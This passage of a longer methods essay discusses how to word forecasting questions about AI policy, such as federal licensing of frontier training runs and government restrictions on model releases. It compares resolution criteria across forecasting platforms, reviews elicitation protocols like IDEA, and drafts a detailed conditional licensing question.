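However, Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it controls, so the government could cut off access almost as effectively after the release as before it. A European firm that had built a product on the model lost access overnight, and the forecast of 25% by 2028 would have been a poor guide to that danger. The forecast would also mislead anyone who took it as the chance that a major government would restrict an advanced model at all, since one did so within two days of the survey's close. Panelists who expected a late date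 argued that governments usually regulate a product's deployment and use rather than its publication, and the June directive fits their argument well.

GPT-5.6 raises a different problem. The government intervened before the public launch, so the timing fits the criterion, but it may only have made a request. The Standard's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* uses the word "request". Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* also refers to "restrictions" and cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department approved the wider release after further tests. When the institute published its results, it said it would monitor the news about GPT-5.6 to see whether the government's actions met the criteria.

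Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* counts restrictions on models that are already public, but only if the company is "legally required" to restrict access. Complying with an informal request does not count. The market was thinly traded and stood at 40% in mid-June.

| | Institute's question | Manifold's market |
|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5 | Does not count: already released | Right kind of action, but the market covers only OpenAI and xAI |
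| Delay of GPT-5.6 | Depends on whether a request can restrict a release | Does not count unless OpenAI had a legal duty to comply |

Neither rule is wrong, and both are clear about Fable 5, but using one as a policy condition causes problems. Suppose a researcher asks forecasters for the risk of a catastrophe if a major government restricts an initial release by 2030, and the risk if none does. If GPT-5.6 doesn't count and no other release qualifies by then, the condition resolves "no". Forecasters would then be scored on their estimates for a world without restrictions, even though in 2026 the US government had suspended one of the most capable models for 18 days and delayed another.

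### Enacted, binding, and by whom

Other questions about AI policy depend on the legal form of a measure. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI* covered the period before 1 January 2026. To count, a bill had to pass both chambers, become law and create "binding requirements" aimed specifically at AI. Executive orders and new agency rules under existing law did not count. The final forecast was 1%, and the question resolved no.

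When the question opened, both chambers of Congress had already passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate AI-generated images of people without their consent. The result is therefore easy to misread as meaning that Congress did nothing about AI. The background text excludes the act because it deals with publishing content. But the criteria also cover laws that restrict the use of AI, and they list prohibited uses as an example of a binding requirement. Without the background text, a reader could have argued that the question should resolve as yes.

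Metaculus' broader question for 2026, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, accepts any statute or executive order that imposes at least one new safety requirement on a private developer or deployer because of a model's general capability. A Manifold market with the same title, which follows the Metaculus ruling, stood at 26% in early May. The White House was then studying a system for vetting new models, and one automated trader had just raised its estimate from 12% to 45% on the news. In late July the 820 forecasters on Metaculus gave 21%, and the question page listed "Watered down EO" as a reason for a lower chance.

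The June executive order had the right legal form for this question, but its framework for developers is voluntary. The directive against Anthropic imposed access controls, which the criteria name as an example of a safety requirement, but on a plain reading an export-control directive is neither a statute nor an executive order. The question could therefore still resolve no for a year that had both, even though a forecaster who cares about the government's power over developers would probably consider the directive more important than the order.

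The Manifold market closest to the licensing question requires a new federal statute or final agency rule that makes licensing or vetting mandatory for models as capable as Mythos. An automated trader bet against it when the market's probability was about 35%. The trader put the true chance at 15 to 18% and gave the carve-outs as the main reason. If that is right, the low estimate is partly a forecast about legal form, and quoting it as the chance that the federal government would start to control such models would be wrong.

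The legal forms a question accepts and its deadline can greatly affect the forecast. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) refers to a question about mandatory safety checks that accepts a law, a regulation or an executive order at any time before 20 January 2029. The forecast on that underlying question was 35% in August 2025. The RAND question ended that year at 1%, but it also allowed three years less, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from legal form.

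Coverage allows a cleaner comparison because one group of forecasters answered every version at the same time. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* splits "restrict" into seven degrees, all of which fit the title. In December 2024 its 13 forecasters gave an 89% chance that the United States would deny transfers to some entities, 10% that it would deny them to at least 100 countries, and 3% that it would deny them to everybody, with either secret licences or no new ones.

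### Policy conditions in the conditional-trees report

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters rated a selection of these, along with popular questions from existing platforms. Several of the 75 concern policy, and the appendix prints the experts' ideas beside the final criteria.

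| Expert's idea | Final criteria |
|---|---|
| An AI disaster leads to very strong coordination between the United States, China and others | An international body verifies compliance with AI standards, includes both countries and has a budget of at least $20 million; a panel agrees that its leaders understand the risk |
| No progress on public debate or regulation by 2030 | Private investment in AI exceeds $500 billion and keeps growing; in the median country surveyed, fewer than 70% of people call AI mostly bad for society |
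| Political leaders pay little attention to AI safety | Congress mentions AI safety much less often than it mentioned Covid in 2021 |

Anyone could apply most of these criteria without dispute. But the first no longer requires a disaster or strong coordination, and it could resolve yes even if the body verified that its members were ignoring the standards. The second doesn't mention regulation, so it could resolve yes in a country that licensed every training run, if investors remained keen and the public calm. Such changes partly reflect the team's stated goals, which were to keep the original meaning, make questions easy to resolve, and adjust or drop elements that made an answer too predictable. Two other ideas dealt directly with missing or inadequate regulation of powerful AI systems, and the appendix lists both as "Not completed".

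One popular forecasting question is whether the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050. A legal limit on the amount of hardware available to any company or person counts, even if a local government sets it. A county that capped the number of servers in a data centre could therefore cause the question to resolve as yes, but a federal law that licensed every large training run without capping hardware would not.

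The forecasters learned almost nothing from this condition. McCaslin and colleagues measured how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction an answer would remove on average, and the computing question scored 0.13%. For a policy A and a catastrophe C, the measure is

share removed = 1 − [P(A) × H(P(C|A)) + (1 − P(A)) × H(P(C|¬A))] / H(P(C))

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). H is zero when an event is certain or impossible and highest when its chance is 50%.

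A low score doesn't prove that a policy is useless. The earlier forecaster gives licensing a 40% chance of adoption and puts the risk at 6% with it and 11% without it. By her estimates, licensing nearly halves the risk, but learning whether Congress adopts it removes only 1.3% of her uncertainty. If she gave adoption a 5% chance and changed nothing else, the score would fall to 0.2%. The score is meant to identify events worth watching for, so even a powerful policy scores low if it will probably never pass.

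The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question that defines policy by its results. Its condition is met if AI kills more than a million people without anybody in control intending it, and the world's response over the next two years reduces the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. One forecaster's extreme answer accounts for much of the score, and so many deaths would be alarming whatever governments did next. Still, the condition avoids the problem of a law that exists only on paper, because a statute or treaty counts only if it works. The expert panel that resolves the question, however, would need to estimate how likely a second disaster would have been without the response, which nobody can observe.

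## How much detail a question should carry

A question needs enough detail for respondents to think about the same policy, but no more than they can use. A researcher can prevent most misreadings by adding details to the condition until only one law fits it. But a long question takes respondents more time, and the answer may apply only to a law that nobody ever passes.

### The case for brief wording

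Details can influence answers in ways the researcher didn't intend, which is why *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* described its scenarios so briefly. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues warn in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that even irrelevant numbers in the background information can anchor experts, pulling their estimates up or down. Suppose a question gives the licensing agency a budget of $300 million a year. Few AI experts know how many inspectors that would pay for. Some would probably take the figure as a sign that the government was serious and others as a sign that it wasn't, so the detail would add a source of disagreement.

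Long questions also take more work to answer. For each risk that an expert rated, the Delphi study asked for two probability distributions and 28 ratings of how vulnerable or responsible different groups and industries were. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers say that dividing the risks more finely would have demanded more than such a study could sustain. Replacing "pragmatic mitigations" with four specific packages would have raised the number of distributions per risk from two to five. Long questions are also more work to write. FutureSearch, the company behind *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built an AI system to write and resolve questions because the work is so laborious.

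A precise condition also fits very few laws. Suppose a question specifies five details, such as the training threshold and the start date, and Congress is equally likely to choose either of two options for each. If the choices are independent, a licensing law has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five. A legislator would therefore almost always have to adjust the estimate to apply it to the bill in front of her. Even a question copied from a bill can soon be out of date. New York's RAISE Act, for example, changed considerably between its passage and the governor's signature.

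Correcting one detail can create a problem elsewhere. When the Delphi researchers tested their survey, they found that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, so they raised it to $100 billion. But they left the upper limit of the level below at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to neither.

These are good reasons to leave out details that don't matter, but weaker reasons to leave out enforcement or the baseline, because respondents have to assume something about both. If the researcher doesn't specify them, each respondent will choose their own assumptions, and usually nobody will know what those were.

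### The case for precise wording

Ronald Howard, who taught decision analysis at Stanford, proposed a test of whether an event is defined clearly enough. The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who can see every future newspaper and instrument reading but has no judgement. The definition passes if she can say whether the event happened without asking what the words mean. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a set of guidelines that recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's version of the test, gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that fails.

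The licensing question fails too. The clairvoyant might see Congress pass a licensing act in 2028, a court suspend half of it, and the agency approve every application within a day. Even knowing all this, she would have to ask whether the United States "requires licences".

Clear definitions are also necessary for finding out who forecasts well, because nobody can score a forecast without knowing whether the event occurred. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that research on forecasting is effectively limited to clearly defined events.

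Decision analysts also imagine a wizard who can change the future but needs a well-defined request. He provides a better test for a policy condition. If a researcher asked him to make the United States require licences for training frontier models, he would need to know whose training requires a licence, from what date, and what should happen to a developer who trains without one. Imagining this request also encourages the interventional reading, because the wizard puts the policy in place himself, so its adoption is not evidence of a recent disaster.

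Abaluck's template, which has five fixed components, is a practical way to make questions this clear. He would also use it for more frequent events, such as model releases and minor security incidents, so that forecasters can build a track record before anyone relies on their estimates of catastrophic risk.

Abaluck's worked example is far clearer than the licensing question, but a clairvoyant would still need clarification to answer it. The condition is that OpenAI deploys GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. He gives three examples of such safeguards: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers who ask high-risk biology questions, and giving different users different levels of access. If OpenAI adopted two of the three, it would be unclear whether the condition applied. The time at risk also depends on the release date.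 The disaster has to happen by June 2029, so a model released on the last possible day has a year to contribute to one, while a model released a year earlier has two.

The example also covers only one branch, which matters more for a policy question. It describes a world where OpenAI releases GPT-7 without the safeguards but gives no alternative to compare it with. OpenAI might instead release the model with safeguards, postpone it, or never release it while a competitor releases something just as capable. Anyone who wants to know what a safeguards requirement would achieve needs a second branch, though Abaluck doesn't, because he wants a forecast that works as an alarm.

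The researcher couldn't reuse the rest of the template for the second branch. Its causal-role component counts a disaster only if access to GPT-7 contributed to it. If OpenAI never releases GPT-7, almost no disaster could count, even if many people died with the help of other models. Suppose the risk of an AI-assisted disaster is 2% if OpenAI releases GPT-7, all of it through that model, and 1.5% if it doesn't, because most attackers would use another model instead. Withholding GPT-7 would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but under the template's definition the reduction would appear to be 2 points. To compare the two worlds, the researcher has to define an outcome that can happen in both, such as a disaster to which any AI system contributed.

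A question can pass the clairvoyant's test and still be about the wrong thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about initial releases, for example, did not cover what mattered to a firm that lost access to Fable 5. Precise wording also can't make a policy's effect on risk observable, because even a clairvoyant sees only what happens, not what would have happened under a different policy.

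A researcher can keep a precise question reasonably short by specifying what the decision-maker controls and leaving open what the forecaster must predict. Congress, for example, can choose a training threshold or a fine, but not whether safety tests will detect a dangerous model. A question that supposed "inspectors identify every dangerous model" would assume much of the answer. The researcher can then ask a few experts for estimates with each remaining detail set one way and then the other, and drop the details that barely change the estimates.

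### Designs between the two

One compromise is to describe two or three versions of a policy and ask everyone for an estimate under each. Because the same people answer each time, the differences show how much each person thinks a detail such as enforcement would matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey did something similar with AI capabilities, asking participants about AI that enabled 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus and AI that enabled 50% to do so. In both cases, participants estimated that the safeguards would bring the risk back close to its baseline, so the finding doesn't depend on one arbitrary percentage.

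Adding detail quickly increases the burden on respondents, however. Asking about three policy versions, two kinds of catastrophe and three dates requires 18 probabilities, and Hemming and colleagues' guide recommends no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Respondents who see several versions may also guess what difference the researcher expects, and Congress may pass a law that falls between the versions.

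Another approach is to ask separately how likely the policy is to pass, how likely an agency is to enforce it if it passes, and how high the risk would be in each case. This shows where people disagree. Suppose two experts think an unenforced licensing law would do nothing:

| | Chance of enforcement | Reduction if enforced | Expected reduction from passing the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25% | 6 points | 1.5 points |
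| Second expert | 75% | 2 points | 1.5 points |

If the researcher asked only about passing the law, the two experts would seem to agree. Separate forecasts let her see that the first expert's answers imply a larger inspection budget would help most, while the second's imply a stronger rule would. She can also score the forecasts about adoption and enforcement within a few years.

But each part needs its own definition, and people who understand Congress may know little about AI. If the researcher uses a different panel for each part, the panels may interpret the same term differently. Legal experts might count one fine a year as enforcement, while AI experts imagine constant inspections, and multiplying their answers would give a figure that neither group believes. The calculation also goes wrong if agencies mostly enforce the law after a serious incident, when the risk may be higher than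 the AI experts assumed.

With a large panel, the researcher can vary the description at random. Four details with two options each make 16 possible descriptions. Each respondent sees one, and the researcher compares everybody whose description included inspections with everybody whose description didn't, then does the same for the other three details. This measures how much each detail changes the average answer, even if respondents don't realise that it affects them. It asks little of each person but needs many people. With 200 experts and a standard deviation of 20 points, each comparison has a standard error of

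20 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 2.8 points

The averages can also mislead if one detail matters only in combination with another. Suppose extending a law to the whole world lowers the risk by another 2 points if agencies enforce it and by nothing if they don't. If half the descriptions include enforcement, worldwide coverage will seem to lower the risk by 1 point, which is wrong for both enforced and unenforced laws. Random combinations can also be implausible, such as a law with no penalties that every developer obeys, and respondents may then adjust the scenario.

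The easiest option is to ask a short question and then record what each respondent assumed. The form might ask about inspections, countries, the start date and what would happen without the law. This takes a few minutes and may reveal policy versions that the researcher hadn't considered. But it can't make the answers comparable, because someone who assumed weak enforcement hasn't given an estimate for strict enforcement. The record may also be incomplete. The Delphi study made written explanations optional in its first round, so people who assumed something without thinking about it had little reason to mention it.

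### Discussion before the final estimate

The IDEA protocol, which grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government, lets experts clear up misunderstandings before they make their final estimates. IDEA stands for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate". The experts first study the questions, ask what they mean and make private estimates. For a probability, each expert gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and gives a best guess last to avoid anchoring on it. The experts then see a chart of the group's answers under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true figure high or low, and clarifies terms that people have read differently. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the researchers average the results.

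The experts don't have to agree on the answer. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* used the protocol with 33 participants from eight countries to discuss military uses of AI and human enhancement, and sought agreement only on what technical terms meant.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on questions they could check later. They asked 76 participants in eight groups to predict 14 measurements at the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but after the first round produced widely different answers, the researchers found that two questions were still ambiguous. They could not check the turtle question, though, because the way the data were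 collected and reported changed during the study.

For one question, participants had to predict how many crown-of-thorns starfish an observer would see, on average, in two minutes of being towed past a particular reef. In one group, whose results appear in Hemming and colleagues' guide, all but one member answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The 2018 study attributes very large improvements like this mainly to clearing up ambiguous language.

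Of the 44 participants who changed any of their best guesses, 36 became more accurate overall. But every group joined the discussion, so the study can't show whether people would have improved just as much by thinking again on their own. The study also took five weeks, and 18 of the 76 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they were too busy.

Discussion may work less well for policy questions. The starfish question had a correct interpretation that the facilitator could explain. If the researcher hasn't decided what "licensing" means, though, each group may settle on a different law. Agreement after a discussion also doesn't show that people now read the question the same way. In a later Forecasting Research Institute study, biorisk forecasts moved much closer together after respondents saw both the results of a trial and one another's forecasts. The respondents could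 have been reacting to the new evidence, the other forecasts or both.

With a small panel of experts, a researcher should probably start with a short question and a record of assumptions, and use the results to choose two or three policy versions. She could then ask for estimates under each version before and after a discussion. She should also follow the guide's advice to hold back background information, such as what other regulators spend on inspections, until everyone has made a first estimate.

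### The licensing question in full

This version supposes that an agency enforces the rule:

> Suppose that a coin toss on 1 January 2027 decides which of two worlds comes about, and that the result gives you no other information. In the world with licensing, US law forbids developers to begin a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without a federal licence for that run. The law applies from 1 January 2029 to 31 December 2050. It binds every company, university and public body, including the armed forces, that trains a model in the United States, and every organisation with its headquarters there, wherever it trains. The licensing agency grants a licence only after government testers have examined the developer's most capable existing model for the ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and evade human control, and the developer has corrected every fault they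 reported. Each year, inspectors check at least 90% of the covered training runs. The agency stops any unlicensed run within 30 days of discovering it and fines companies at least 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Congress and the courts leave all of this unchanged until the end of 2050. In the world without licensing, no federal or state law requires permission to train an AI model at any time before the end of 2050. In both worlds, governments and developers may adopt or drop any other measures, including audits, rules about releasing models and voluntary commitments. Other countries may or may not copy US policy, and developers may move abroad, speed up or slow down. Given the responses you think likely in each world, what is the probability, in each, that between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2050 an event or connected series of events kills at least 1 million people within 12 months,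 anywhere in the world, and that those deaths would not have happened without the actions or assistance of an AI system?

Most respondents could read this in about two minutes. They would still have to judge whether the tests would detect a dangerous model, how other countries would respond, and how much of the risk comes from developers outside the law. The survey is meant to measure substantive disagreement on these points.

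Some of the choices are debatable. The threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations for more than two decades, and in that time developers may learn to train equally dangerous models with much less computation. A forecaster who expects this will think the law becomes less effective over time. Representative Casar's bill would instead let an official adjust its threshold every year. To find out how much that matters, a researcher could add a second version of the policy with an adjustable threshold. The outcome also requires a judgement about what would have happened without AI, so a platform that wanted to resolve the question would need a panel for difficult cases.

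A second version asks about passing the bill:

> Suppose that in June 2027 Congress considers a bill with the licensing requirement, coverage, start date and fines described above. The bill authorises inspections but doesn't guarantee money for them. A coin toss decides whether it becomes law, and the result gives you no other information. If the bill becomes law, assume whatever you think likely about later budgets, inspections, court rulings, amendments and repeal. If it fails, Congress may pass the same bill later, pass a different one or do nothing. In both cases, other governments and developers respond as you think likely. What is the probability of the outcome described above if the bill becomes law, and if it fails?

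Legislators voting on the bill and funders considering a campaign for it need the second version. The first is more useful to officials designing the inspection system and researchers working on inspection methods. An official could ask the first version twice, assuming that inspectors check 50% of training runs and then 90%, to find out what the additional inspections would achieve.

Suppose an expert gives these answers:

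| | Without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced rule | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Passing the bill | 9% | 8% | 1 point |

The expert thinks a working licensing system would halve the risk, from 10% to 5%, but that passing this bill would do much less. This is partly because she doubts the law would be enforced, and partly because the baseline is different. Congress might pass a licensing law later if this bill fails, so her estimate of the risk without the bill is 9% instead of 10%. A campaigner who used the 5-point reduction to argue for the bill would be promising inspections that she doesn't expect.

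### Reading an estimate with fixed wording

Most readers find an estimate after the survey has closed, so they can't ask respondents what they assumed. If the published wording leaves several of the following points open, the estimate may still show that respondents expect the policy to help, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to use in a cost-benefit comparison.

1. Find the wording that respondents saw. Summaries often leave out countries, dates or whole measures.
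2. Identify the baseline. If respondents compared the policy with their own overall forecast and also estimated its chance of adoption, divide the reduction by the chance of non-adoption. This works only for observational estimates.
3. Check whether the question supposes that the policy has passed, that developers obey it, or that an agency enforces it. Don't use an estimate for one of these as if it applied to another.
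4. Compare the countries, developers and dates in the question with those in the law you care about.
5. Check how much harm counts as a catastrophe, by what date, and whether AI has to have caused it.
6. Check whether the question told respondents to treat adoption as an act. If it didn't, the difference between their two answers may partly reflect whatever led to the policy.
7. If the survey reports medians, look for the median of each respondent's own reduction. The difference between two medians can be much larger or smaller.
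8. Check what has happened since the survey. A new law or a more capable AI system may have changed the baseline, or the condition may already have come true.
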